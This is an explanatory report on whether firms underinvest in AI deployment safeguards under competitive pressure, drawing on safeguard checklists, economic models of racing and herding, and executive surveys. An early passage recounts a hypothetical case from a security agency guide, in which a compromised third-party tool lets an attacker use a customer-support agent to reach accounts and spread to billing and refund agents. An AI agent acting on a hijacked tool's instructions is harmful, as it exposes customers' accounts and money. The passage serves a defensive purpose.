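# How executives weigh AI risk under competitive pressure, and whether firms will spend too little on safeguards

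## The decision executives face and what counts as too little protection

Firms that use artificial intelligence (AI) must decide how much to spend on preventing the harm it may do, and how long to delay a launch while they prepare. The decision now comes up in most industries. In the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, 69 percent of firms use some form of AI, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. A common worry is that executives who fear falling behind their rivals will launch too early and protect too little. Economists, psychologists and management researchers have each studied parts of this problem, often in settings other than AI.

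For example, executives may have to decide when to launch an AI agent to handle customer support requests. An agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that can take actions as well as answer questions. This one could look up an account, change an address or issue a refund. The company can launch it now, or wait three months while engineers test it, limit the systems it can reach and set up monitoring. During those three months, the company keeps paying people to do the work, and a rival may launch first.

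The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes how such a launch could go wrong. In its hypothetical case, an organisation adds an outside firm's scheduling tool to its support agent without a thorough review and gives the tool broad access from the start. An attacker takes over the tool. The support agent still relies on permissions it received earlier, so the attacker can use the agent to reach customer accounts, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Each of the organisation's mistakes would have saved it time at launch.

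The company in this example is a deployer, meaning a firm that uses an AI system in its own operations or products, whether or not it built the system. A deployment safeguard is anything a deployer spends money on or accepts delay for to make harm from the system less likely or less severe.

### Who takes part, and what they stand to gain or lose

The chief executive usually makes the final decision. In a survey of nearly 2,400 executives by the consultancy BCG, almost three quarters of the CEOs said they were their organisation's main decision maker on AI, and half believed their job was at risk if AI did not pay off. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports a survey of 900 CEOs in which 80 percent of the Americans thought a failed AI effort would put their job at risk. In the same survey, 81 percent expected another CEO to lose their job over an AI failure or crisis.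 That question combines projects that earn nothing with projects that do damage, so the answers do not show which outcome CEOs fear more, and only fear of damage is a reason to wait the three months.

Executive pay tends to favour launching. *What Companies Reward*, by Hodgson and Jones, found that among US public companies that mix financial and other measures in annual bonuses, the financial ones typically carry 70 to 75 percent of the weight. Long-term awards depend mainly on shareholder return and profit. Few companies tie executive pay specifically to AI work. *AI in Incentive Plans*, by the pay consultant Haggerty, reviewed about 2,500 company filings from 2026 and found 58 that put AI into executive incentives, mostly to reward adoption and the building of new capabilities. One industrial company replaced an environmental and social component of its bonus with a measure of AI adoption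 and use, worth about 5 percent. There are exceptions, such as an executive whose personal goals include setting guidelines for AI use and managing its risks. Financial measures also reflect some risk, since a bad data leak would cut profit and perhaps the share price. But a delay is certain to cost money this year, while a leak may never happen.

US law gives directors considerable protection if they oversee the company in good faith. In Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, shareholders can sue directors for failing to monitor the business, but they must show bad faith. In August 2026 the court dismissed a suit over the door plug that blew off a Boeing aircraft in 2024, because the directors had a working system of safety reports and had used their judgement in responding to them (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight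 Claim Against Boeing*). Directors do not have this discretion where the law imposes a clear duty. As of May 2026 no Delaware court had ruled on a claim of this type about AI (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). If the Boeing reasoning carries over, a board that asks for regular reports on the support agent and acts on them in good faith faces little legal risk from shareholders, even if the agent later does harm.

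Lower-ranking executives face conflicting pressures. ABA Journal's *Company execs who don’t deliver on AI may face job risks* cites a poll in which 74 percent of chief information officers thought their job would be at risk without measurable gains from AI. Security chiefs have more reason to want the delay. In Splunk's *The CISO Report 2026* (2026), 78 percent of the 650 surveyed worried about their own liability for security incidents. But they may lack the means to act on that worry. Cybersecurity Dive reports on a survey of 1,600 security chiefs in which eight in ten said their company expected them to manage AI risks without a matching increase in resources or expertise. The sponsors of these polls sell software to the people they surveyed. The customer service department, which would run the agent, is mostly under pressure to adopt AI. In a survey of 321 service leaders by the research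 firm Gartner (2026), 91 percent reported pressure from senior executives to implement it.

It is often unclear who settles the matter when these people disagree, so a security chief who wants three more months may not know whom to persuade. Gerut also describes a small poll by the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer (116 respondents), in which 34 percent of senior executives below the CEO said it was consistently clear who makes decisions about AI, compared with 53 percent of board members. One of the firm's managing directors gave Fortune (2026) a milder explanation for a similar split in an earlier poll, saying that AI touches nearly every function, so executives see shared responsibility where directors see nobody in charge.

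### The main safeguards

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) gives companies a checklist for launching an agent. It overlaps heavily with the Directorate's guide and advice from ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants. The table applies their main items, and one that customers ask for, to the support agent. Because published prices are scarce, the table bases its costs on the kind of work each safeguard takes.

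| Safeguard | What it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch, including staged attacks | Wrong answers, leaks and manipulation that customers or attackers would otherwise find first | Money and delay |
| Access limits | A misled or hijacked agent reaching accounts and payments it has no need to touch | Some money and delay; the agent can do less |
| Isolation from other systems | A fault in the support agent spreading to billing or refunds | Money and some delay |
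| Staged release to a few customers | A fault reaching every customer at once | Mostly delay |
| Monitoring and logs | Failures that go unnoticed because the final answer looks fine | Money, for as long as the agent runs |
| Human approval of high-impact actions | Large or irreversible mistakes, such as deleting records | Staff time, and a delay on each case |
| A route to a human agent | Customers stuck with a system that cannot help them | Staff time |
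| A way to stop or roll back the agent | Harm continuing after someone has noticed it | Some money; lost service when used |
| A named person responsible | Warnings that nobody acts on | Little money |

Some spending on safeguards pays for itself. Huo and colleagues argue that a failure is orders of magnitude cheaper to fix in a realistic test environment than after launch, though they give no figures. Customers also want some safeguards. In a Gartner (2026) survey of 3,566 customers, 87 percent said it was essential that companies using generative AI for support offer a way to reach a human.

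Three months of testing would still not catch everything. Comprehensive tests of an agent that works in many steps cost more than most deployers can afford, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which argues for human supervision while the agent runs. So instead of choosing between launching now and launching later, a company can launch to a few customers and learn from them. The software company Salesforce did this with its own help agent. It admitted only 10 percent of logged-in users in the first week, so staff had fewer than 150 conversations to read by hand. The Directorate and its partners are more cautious and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. By that advice, an agent with free access to customer accounts and refunds should not launch even after three months of testing.

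### Three benchmarks for "too little"

Underinvestment means spending less on safeguards than some benchmark requires, and people who disagree about whether firms underinvest often have different benchmarks in mind. One benchmark is the private optimum, the safeguard spending that minimises the firm's own total cost, given correct beliefs about risk. Another is the social optimum, the spending that minimises total cost when harm to everyone is included. A third is the declared standard, which is whatever the firm has said it will do in a policy, contract or public promise.

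The private and social optima differ because of external harm, which is harm from a firm's AI system that falls on others and that the firm does not pay for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this a typical market failure. The report mainly discusses companies that develop AI models, but the same logic applies to companies that deploy them.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the benchmarks differ. Suppose the support agent may cause one serious data leak in its first year. A leak would cost the company $5 million in fines, repairs and lost business, and would cost its customers another $10 million that nobody repays. The company can buy a basic package of safeguards, a full package or none.

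| Package | Cost of safeguards | Chance of a leak | Expected total cost to the company | Expected total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Basic | $200,000 | 4% | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| Full | $500,000 | 1% | $550,000 | $650,000 |

With the basic package, the company spends $200,000 and faces an expected loss of $200,000 (4 percent of $5 million). No other choice costs the company less in total, so the basic package meets the private optimum. It fails the social optimum because the full package would cost the company and everyone else $150,000 less in total. It also fails the company's declared standard if that standard requires an outside security test before every launch and only the full package includes one. If the standard requires only a written risk assessment, the company could comply without buying any safeguards.

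Each benchmark is hard to apply. Nobody knows the true chance of a leak, so outsiders can rarely prove that a firm has missed its private optimum, and finding the social optimum also requires putting a price on harm to strangers. A declared standard is easier to check, but many firms may not have one. PwC's *Are companies thinking systematically about AI risk?* (2026) reports that only 51 percent of companies had formalised their approach to AI risk. Even with a careful method, a company must still choose its standard. *READY or Not* (2026), for example, presents a procedure that finds the cheapest arrangement of human oversight that keeps an agent within the company's chosen limits on reliability and risk, and then checks the result on fresh cases.

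### Why executives might fall short

Competitive pressure is the expected loss of customers, investors, staff or position if rivals adopt AI sooner or more widely. In the example, suppose the basic package takes a month to install and, because of a rival's launch, that delay costs the company another $150,000 in lost customers. The package's total cost rises to $550,000, and launching with no safeguards becomes the company's private optimum, although the agent is as dangerous as before. The social optimum doesn't change, because customers who leave for an equally good rival are no loss to society. An executive's fear of falling behind may be larger or smaller than the real pressure. If no rival is about to launch, an executive who skips the safeguards out of fear misses the private optimum as well as the social one.

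Escalation of commitment means continuing to put resources into a failing course of action after clear signs that stopping would be better. It could keep executives from using the most drastic safeguard, which is halting a project. Only 6 percent of respondents told BCG (2026) that their organisation would pull back on AI investment if it missed its financial goals over the next 12 months. This makes escalation possible, but it may also reflect sensible patience with slow returns.

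Optimism bias means judging good outcomes more likely, or bad ones less likely, than the evidence warrants. Even with no rivals, an executive who puts the chance of a leak at 1 percent when it is 10 percent will see no point in paying for the basic package.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Economists use models to work out what firms would do under stated assumptions. The models can show when competition should lower safeguard spending and when it should raise it, but other research is needed to find out whether the assumptions fit a given industry. Experiments are the best evidence on causes. For instance, a researcher can tell a random half of a group of firms how many of their rivals use AI. If the two halves later differ by more than chance would produce, the information caused the difference. But firms may behave differently over years than over the few months of a study.

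Surveys record what people say, so they are good evidence of what people fear but weaker evidence of what they do. Correlations in surveys can also mislead. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports that 81 percent of organisations that described their guardrails as fully mature had rolled back an AI agent in customer service, a higher rate than among organisations generally. Guardrails are unlikely to make agents fail. These firms may notice failures that others miss, or they may have built the guardrails after an earlier failure.

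Inspections show which safeguards exist. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7 to 8 percent of the tests dealt with matters such as security, performance and resilience. This is stronger evidence than people's opinions of their own testing, but a count of tests doesn't measure spending, and a company's private code may look different. Case reports show who raised a warning, who overruled it and what happened next. They seldom show how common such events are, because nobody has a reason to investigate a launch that goes well.

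Hardly any of this research measures spending on safeguards directly. According to BCG, companies expected to raise their AI spending from 0.8 to about 1.7 percent of revenue in 2026, but that figure covers technology, data, training and outside fees and does not separate out protection. Customer service leaders told Gartner (2026) that their AI spending had grown by 38 percent while their overall budgets grew by 2 percent, also without a separate figure for safeguards. The nearest substitute may be cyber security budgets, which have grown faster than security chiefs projected, according to BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026). But those budgets also pay for defence against other people's AI, and they leave out much of what would keep a support agent from giving a customer bad advice. Bengio and colleagues note that, without better incident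 reporting and monitoring, it is hard to tell how consistently organisations apply their risk practices or how well those practices work. A forecast of where firms will underinvest therefore has to combine several kinds of indirect evidence, and it deserves most confidence where those kinds of evidence agree.

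## What economic models predict about competition and safeguards

Competition leads firms to cut safeguards in some economic models and to buy more in others. The models differ mostly in how much an incident costs the firm and how much a delay costs it. Competition can raise both costs. A model of a single firm shows how they trade off.

### A model of one firm's spending

Suppose the company launching a support agent can spend any amount on safeguards, instead of choosing among fixed packages. It spends s million dollars a year, and the probability of a serious incident during the year is p(s), which falls as spending rises. An incident would cost the company itself L million dollars. The company wants to minimise its spending plus its expected loss, s + p(s)L.

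Suppose, using different numbers from the earlier example, that p(s) = 0.20·exp(−4s), with s in millions of dollars, and L = $5 million. Without safeguards the company has a 20 percent chance of an incident, and every $173,000 it spends cuts that chance in half. It should keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. The first-order condition is −p′(s)L = 1. Here −p′(s) = 0.80·exp(−4s), so the condition becomes 4·exp(−4s) = 1, which gives s = ln(4)/4, or about 0.347. The private optimum is therefore about $347,000, which leaves a 5 percent chance of an incident.

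If an incident would also cost outsiders $5 million that the company never pays, the socially optimal spending on safeguards is based on the full $10 million loss. The table compares the company's optimum and the social optimum with what the company would spend if its executives underestimate the risk, if safeguards delay the launch, or both.

| Situation | First-order condition | Spending | True yearly risk |
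|---|---|---|---|
| Social optimum | 8·exp(−4s) = 1 | $520,000 | 2.5% |
| Private optimum | 4·exp(−4s) = 1 | $347,000 | 5% |
| Executives believe the starting risk is 10% | 2·exp(−4s) = 1 | $173,000 | 10% |
| Delay doubles the effective price of safeguards | 4·exp(−4s) = 2 | $173,000 | 10% |
| Both of these | 2·exp(−4s) = 2 | $0 | 20% |

If c is the full price of a dollar's worth of safeguards, including the cost of delay, an executive with correct beliefs spends ln(0.8L/c)/4, or nothing if 0.8L/c is below one. Doubling c has the same effect as halving L or halving the executive's estimate of the risk. Each of these changes cuts the budget by $173,000, so two such changes eliminate it.

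Delay raises c partly because the company loses sales to rivals. As in the earlier example, those lost sales are a private cost but largely not a social one, though society does lose something if customers preferred the delayed product or if the company keeps paying people for work the agent could have done. If lost sales account for the whole increase in c, the social optimum stays at $520,000 while the company cuts its spending to $173,000. An executive who wrongly believes a rival is about to launch makes the same cut, even though the private optimum is still $347,000.

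That mistake, spending $173,000 instead of $347,000, raises the company's own expected cost by only about $77,000 a year, while the expected harm to outsiders rises by $250,000. The company may not notice the mistake, because at a 10 percent yearly risk, an average of nine years in ten pass without an incident.

### How a firm's own losses limit its spending

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb studied the same trade-off for computer security in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). They found that, for two families of risk curves, a firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the loss it would expect without protection. The same limit holds for the curve used here. Without safeguards, the company would expect to lose $1 million a year (20 percent of $5 million), and its best budget is 35 percent of that loss.

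The 37 percent limit depends on how risk falls as spending rises. If a company expected to lose $1 million, and a single $900,000 safeguard removed the whole risk while anything cheaper did nothing, it should spend 90 percent of its expected loss. The limit also covers only the company's own losses. In the example, the social optimum is 52 percent of the company's expected loss, so a company that follows the 37 percent rule will still spend less than the social optimum.

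Small firms face a tighter limit on their losses because they cannot pay more than they are worth. Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. Suppose a start-up worth $2.5 million runs the same agent. A court could hold it responsible for all $10 million of harm, but the owners would lose at most $2.5 million, so the start-up would spend $173,000 on safeguards and run a 10 percent risk. If it were worth $1.25 million or less, it would spend nothing. Stricter liability would not change what the start-up spends in either case, though compulsory insurance might.

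### Racing models

In a racing model, most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes the basic trade-off between spending resources on performance, which raises the chance of winning, and spending them on safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman considered teams racing to build the first powerful AI, where a team could move faster by skimping on precautions. They found that adding teams or letting them learn about one another's capabilities could increase the danger.

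More recent models explain when firms race even though they would all prefer not to. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) analyzes firms competing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed humans at a wide range of cognitive tasks. When the same resources are divided among more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed and less to safety. Above a critical market size, they race even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

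Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons labs race. Each lab wants to take the prize from its rivals, and each counts only its own share of the danger it creates. Under a common rule that slowed every lab together, the labs would jointly accept another month of delay if it reduced the hazard (the accumulated risk of catastrophe) by at least r, the monthly rate at which they discount later profits. A lab racing on its own requires a reduction of at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain.

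With three labs, Gan sets r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. The safety gain that a lab requires from a month's delay rises from 0.25 to 0.75 percent because each lab counts only a third of the hazard, and the contest for the prize adds another 7.5 percentage points. A racing lab therefore requires about 33 times as much safety from the delay as the labs would if they decided together. Most of this increase comes from the contest, but Gan chose κ so that the labs in the model would race at an assumed speed. The contest's share of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap, while removing it second closes only 39 percent.

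Firms can also restrain themselves without a rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed from moment to moment while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. If either firm gets ahead of that knowledge, it exposes both to a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is low. As the danger rises, pacing, in which the leader slows down to let safety knowledge catch up, also becomes stable, and at high levels of danger it is the only stable outcome. At intermediate levels, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

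In one of their numerical examples in this middle range, two level firms each earn 0.40 per unit of current profit if both pace and 0.345 if both race, so both would rather pace. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only 0.340, less than if it had raced too. Mutual restraint is also harder when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that breaks the arrangement can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

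Some behavioural evidence supports the idea that trailing firms take more risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices and chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. But the race was designed so that unsafe development was faster and helped participants catch up, which may not be true for deployers.

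The reward for speed applies only partly to deployers. A company that launches an AI support agent three months early saves three months of wages and may win some customers, but most of that lead will disappear if its rivals can then buy a similar system. A bank whose customers rarely switch, or a marketplace that becomes more useful as more people join, could keep an early lead for longer.

The assumption that a disaster harms every firm applies less well to companies that deploy AI. If one retailer's AI agent leaks data, its rivals do not go out of business and may gain customers. A deployer can therefore protect itself by waiting, which the labs in these models cannot do. It also has less reason to care whether its rivals are careful, so the kind of mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe would be hard to sustain. The models fit better in industries where one firm's scandal damages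 trust in all the others, or where most firms depend on the same AI supplier.

The idea that safeguards and speed compete for resources applies best to skilled staff and time, because the same engineers may have to finish the agent and test it. It applies less well to money, since most large companies can pay for monitoring without slowing the launch.

### Launching first or letting a rival go first

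*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models the choice between launching now and testing first. The model is about AI developers, but it is closer to a deployer's decision than models of a race to a catastrophic invention are. Two firms each have a technology that may be unsafe. Each firm can launch in the first period, which reveals to everyone whether its product is safe, or run a trial that gives it an imperfect answer. Launching first wins a larger share of the market. If the product turns out to be unsafe, the firm can withdraw it, but it pays for only part of the harm already done.

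Competition can lead two firms to launch a technology too early or too late. Each may launch too early because it fears the other will get ahead, even though the two would earn more in total by testing. Or each may wait too long, hoping to learn from the other's mistakes. Waiting too long is more likely when trials are imprecise and the two technologies are so similar that one firm's experience teaches the other a lot about its own product. For a given first-mover advantage, Choi and colleagues find that firms launch too early when the technology is probably safe and wait too long when it is riskier. At still higher risk, neither firm launches early, with or without competition.

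Sometimes both firms waiting and both launching early are stable outcomes, and the firms launch early only because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. A company in such a race might wait if it had credible evidence that its rival intended to wait too.

Their model also includes the external benefits of an early launch, which the spending model leaves out. Customers may value a service at more than they pay for it, so external harm does not by itself prove that a launch is premature. A monopolist launches at the right time for society only if the ratio of external harm to the harm the firm pays for equals the ratio of customers' net benefit to the firm's profit. In the spending example, where outsiders and the company each lose $5 million in an incident, a monopolist would launch at the right time if customers gained as much from the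 agent as the company did.

### Managers who copy one another

An executive may also launch early to protect their reputation, even if the company gains nothing. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed how this can happen in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990). In their model, managers want others to think they have good judgement. Able managers tend to receive the same information and so make the same mistakes, whereas poor managers act on noise. A manager therefore looks less competent after failing alone than after failing alongside others, because a shared failure suggests that the evidence misled able managers too.

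A simple calculation shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose half of all executives are able. They all see the same evidence, which points the right way 70 percent of the time, and the others effectively toss coins. Two executives decide in turn whether to launch an agent. If investors assume that both acted on their own evidence, this is the probability they will assign to the second executive being able:

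| Second executive's choice | Proved right | Proved wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 64% | 53% |
| Opposite to the first | 47% | 20% |

The second executive looks more able by copying the first, whatever happens. Two able executives would never have disagreed, so an executive who disagrees and turns out to be right still looks worse than one who copies a mistake. An executive whose own tests suggest that the agent is unsafe therefore has a reason to ignore them once a competitor has launched. This incentive is weaker if the executive also cares a lot about profit, and it largely disappears if able people often reach different conclusions.

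The model predicts that firms in an industry will act alike, but they could all wait rather than launch. If the first executive waits, the second has the same reason to copy that decision as to copy a launch. Executives may also copy safeguards. Once every competitor has staff reviewing refunds, a company that skips the review and suffers a fraud will have failed alone. Whether firms act carefully depends on who moves first and what the others can see. Launch dates are public but testing usually isn't, so executives may find it easier to copy a quick launch than careful testing.

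### How competition can raise safety investment

In the models so far, a firm takes business from its rivals by being faster, but it might also do so by being safer. Tsoy (2026) models this possibility in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. One company provides a language model, and several competing firms use it to lower their costs. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies with customer service chatbots. A chatbot might damage its agency's reputation by giving unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking.

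Events unfold in four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each agency negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each agency decides how much further safety training to pay for.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

An agency's cost per unit sold is a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where k is the amount of safety data the agency collects and n is the amount the provider collects. The exponent ρ is below one because the provider's data fits each agency's work less well. The parameter b reflects how expensive accidents are, and β reflects how quickly training prevents them. The formula has the same form as one of Gordon and Loeb's curves.

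More safety training means fewer accidents, so each booking costs the agency less. The agency can then sell more bookings, including some it takes from other agencies. The bookings it takes are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole, so competing agencies invest more in training than they would if they were maximising their joint profit.

The size of this effect depends on the number of firms, m, and on how similar their products are, γ, which runs from zero to one. By Tsoy's formulas, a competing firm gains (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times as much from cutting its own costs as the industry does. If γ is 0.8, the ratio is 1.7 with two firms and 3.7 with five. If β is one, each of the five firms aims for about 1.9 times the safety level that would maximise joint profit.

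Adding competitors can still lower each firm's investment, because each firm earns less in a crowded market and has less to gain from preventing accidents. In the same example, going from two firms to five lowers each firm's own target by about 20 percent. The target that would maximise joint profit falls by even more, so the ratio of the first to the second rises. Spending could therefore fall after new competitors arrive and still be high relative to the joint-profit benchmark.

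The provider, by contrast, has more reason to invest in safety training when it has more customers, because its training benefits every agency. With enough customers, it may invest so much that the agencies stop doing their own training. But it can recover only part of the benefit through its fees, so it may still invest less than would be best for the industry. Adding agencies lowers total safety investment when there are few of them and raises it when there are many. If the agencies use a free, downloadable model instead, total investment is generally lower because they lose the benefit of the provider's training.

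Several assumptions favour safety in this model. The agencies are fined or lose reputation for their accidents. Safety training costs them money but takes no time, and it never makes the chatbot less useful. The agencies are alike, and none can use AI to drive the others out of business. Tsoy analyses ordinary errors, not catastrophes. The main measure of welfare also leaves out the harm accidents do to customers. Firms can therefore do more safety training than would maximise their joint profit, and even more than is best by that measure, and still do less than is best for society.

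Rinehart (2026) makes a similar argument about developers in a think-tank commentary, *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*. Rinehart agrees that competition pressures AI companies to release models quickly, but argues that the same pressure has given them strong incentives to build better tools for making models behave as intended.

### What decides the direction

Gan's labs try to take business from their rivals by arriving early, while Tsoy's travel agencies try to do so by having fewer accidents. In the spending model, which depends on the ratio L/c, the first motive raises the cost of delay, c, and the second raises the cost of an incident, L. Competition lowers safeguard spending if it raises c by a larger proportion than L, and increases spending if it raises L by a larger proportion than c.

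For example, suppose competition means that customers worth another $5 million would leave the company after an incident. L then rises to $10 million, and the company spends $520,000, which is the social optimum. The prospect of losing those customers makes the company act as if it paid for the harm to outsiders. If even more customers would leave, the company would spend more than the social optimum, because business that moves to a rival is a loss to the company but not to society. If L stays at $10 million but competition also doubles the cost of delay, spending falls back to $347,000, the same as before either change.

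Whether L rises depends on whether customers find out about failures and can go elsewhere. A company may lose many customers over a data leak it has to announce. It loses very few over bad advice that nobody traces to the agent, even if the advice does more harm in total. Competition also makes each remaining customer less profitable, so the company has less to lose. A company close to bankruptcy may hardly care about L.

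Whether competition raises c, the cost of a safeguard, depends on how long an early lead lasts and how much time the safeguard takes. Monitoring and logging after launch don't give rivals a head start, so competition should barely affect their cost. Pre-launch testing and staged releases take time, so competition makes them more expensive. The models therefore predict that competitive pressure will change the mix of safeguards even where total spending stays the same. They also predict that companies in a hurry will cut back first on safeguards that delay launch, especially where customers would be slow to notice the difference.

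## What executives say about AI risk and about falling behind

The spending model assumes that executives estimate how likely an incident is and multiply that by what it would cost. Managers rarely think this way, according to March and Shapira's *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), which drew on several earlier studies of executives. The managers in those studies paid little attention to probability estimates and thought mostly about how much they could lose. Their willingness to take risks depended on which performance target they had in mind. They also distinguished gambling from risk taking, which they saw as a matter of skill. Shapira later surveyed 700 managers for a book. According to its publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, executives imagine possible scenarios instead of estimating probabilities.

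If March and Shapira are right, an executive who calls a data leak a serious risk may mean that a leak would be terrible, not that one is likely. Executives will also tend to worry about what their company measures, so if it has a target for AI revenue but none for AI incidents, they will give revenue more attention. None of the main AI surveys reports how likely executives think an incident is, so the surveys can't show whether executives underestimate the risk. They can show what executives worry about, though the wording often leaves even that unclear.

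### The main surveys

Most of these surveys come from companies that sell AI products or advice. The Harris Poll surveyed chief executives for two reports by the software company Dataiku, *Global AI Confessions Report* (2025) and *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026). BCG runs an annual survey called AI Radar and also produced *The CEO Insomnia Index* (2026), about stress, and *Split Decisions* (2026), about CEOs and their boards. The other surveys are Cisco's *How CEOs see AI in 2026*, Vistra's *AI anxiety outranks economic concerns as top business risk* (2025), Deloitte's *CFOs Face Pressure to Deploy AI Quickly While Managing Risk* (2026), and *Executive Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Opportunities and Risks*, by Beasley, Branson and Pagach, three accounting professors at North Carolina State University.

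| Survey | Respondents | Date | Sponsor's business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataiku, 2025 | 504 CEOs in four countries; revenue above $500 million | January–February 2025 | Software for building and governing AI |
| Dataiku, 2026 | 900 CEOs in eight countries; revenue above $500 million | February–March 2026 | As above |
| BCG, AI Radar | 2,360 executives in 16 markets, including 640 CEOs | Published January 2026 | Consulting, including AI strategy |
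| BCG, Insomnia Index | 500 CEOs; revenue of at least $100 million | January 2026 | As above |
| BCG, Split Decisions | 351 CEOs and 274 board members; revenue of at least $100 million | March 2026 | As above |
| Cisco | 2,500 CEOs in 23 countries | Not stated | Networks and AI infrastructure |
| Vistra | 251 senior decision makers at mid-sized US companies | Published November 2025 | Business services, including compliance |
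| Beasley and colleagues | 1,735 executives worldwide, 13 percent of them CEOs | Fall 2025 | University, with the accounting body AICPA-CIMA |
| Deloitte | 200 North American chief financial officers (CFOs); revenue of at least $1 billion | May–June 2026 | Audit and consulting |

These surveys cover four things: the harm executives think AI could do, the consequences of falling behind rivals, the risk to their own jobs, and pressure from their boards. Journalists often group all four together as "AI anxiety", although they can lead an executive to opposite decisions.

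### Harm from AI

For AI Radar, BCG asked executives to name the three AI risks that concerned them most. Data privacy and cyber security came first with 53 percent, followed by a lack of control or understanding of AI decisions (41 percent), regulatory problems (39 percent) and technological failure (38 percent). The first three had fallen by 12, 7 and 5 percentage points since 2025, while technological failure, geopolitical instability and environmental impact had gained a combined 24 points, exactly the total that the first three lost. Because executives who can name only three risks must drop one to add another, the results show a change in what they worry about but don't measure whether they worry less overall.

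In the Deloitte survey, 46 percent of finance chiefs named unclear or unpredictable costs as their biggest internal concern about AI. Their leading external concern was litigation over the use of protected or private content (43 percent), just ahead of cybersecurity (41 percent). Among CEOs surveyed by Dataiku in 2026, 79 percent were concerned about legal exposure from AI agents, and 57 percent thought that being unable to explain an AI decision could cause a crisis of trust or damage the brand.

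Nearly all of these are losses to the company itself. Harm to a customer who follows bad advice from a support agent matters in these answers only if the customer sues, leaves or complains to a regulator. These worries give executives a reason to spend up to the private optimum on safeguards, but no reason to spend up to the social optimum. The questions may be partly responsible, since they gave executives few chances to express concern for anyone else, but few executives took the chances they had. In AI Radar, only 13 percent put environmental impact among their top three AI risks. BCG's *How Intense Is CEO Pressure Right Now?*, which covers a second round of the stress survey in mid-2026, found that 15 percent of CEOs worried their approach to AI could erode employees' trust. In a separate survey of 500 employees, 40 percent said their CEO had not been open enough about what AI would mean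 for their jobs.

### Falling behind

Estimates of how many executives fear falling behind range from 3 to 65 percent. The highest comes from Cisco, which reports that 65 percent of CEOs fear their business is missing opportunities because of a lack of investment. But a company can miss an opportunity without losing anything to a rival, so this figure probably overstates how many CEOs feel competitive pressure.

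Channel Post MEA's *Dataiku Survey* reports that 56 percent of CEOs thought competitors had stronger AI strategies, compared with 54 percent in 2025. A CEO might believe this without being afraid, and the belief isn't very pessimistic. In any industry, every company except the leader has at least one competitor with a better strategy, so a figure well above 56 percent would be realistic.

Beasley and colleagues asked how concerned organisations were that competitors were using generative AI more effectively than they were. On a five-point scale, 30 percent chose one of the two highest levels of concern. The share was 38 percent among publicly traded companies and 29 percent among organisations with revenue below $10 million.

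The lowest figures come from AI Radar, in which BCG asked CEOs which statement best described how they felt about investing in AI. In the UK, 26 percent chose feeling pressured to act or risk falling behind, compared with 23 percent in the US, 20 percent in Japan, 8 percent in Greater China and 3 percent in India. BCG concludes that CEOs in India and Greater China are more likely to act because they see the value of AI than because they feel pressure.

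Beasley and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern. Concern about competitors was lowest in North America, at 22 percent, and reached 39 percent in Central and South Asia and 41 percent in East and Southeast Asia. The two surveys had roughly similar results for Western executives but different results for Asian ones. The form of BCG's question could explain much of this difference. Each CEO could choose only one description, and 76 percent of those in India said they were confident that AI would pay off, so at most 24 percent could report pressure. In the other survey, people could report both. In Central and South Asia, 42 percent said AI was giving their organisation a significant strategic advantage, and almost as many were concerned about competitors. Asian executives may therefore be more confident than Western ones and still just as afraid of falling behind. The difference in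 respondents may also matter, since most of the people Beasley and colleagues surveyed were not CEOs and a third worked for very small organisations.

A company that lags in adopting AI can also lose executives. In the Vistra survey, 45 percent said they would leave a company that fell significantly behind, and another 30 percent said it would affect their loyalty. This is easy to say in a survey, and probably few of them would resign over it. But an executive who believes colleagues feel this way has another reason to launch early.

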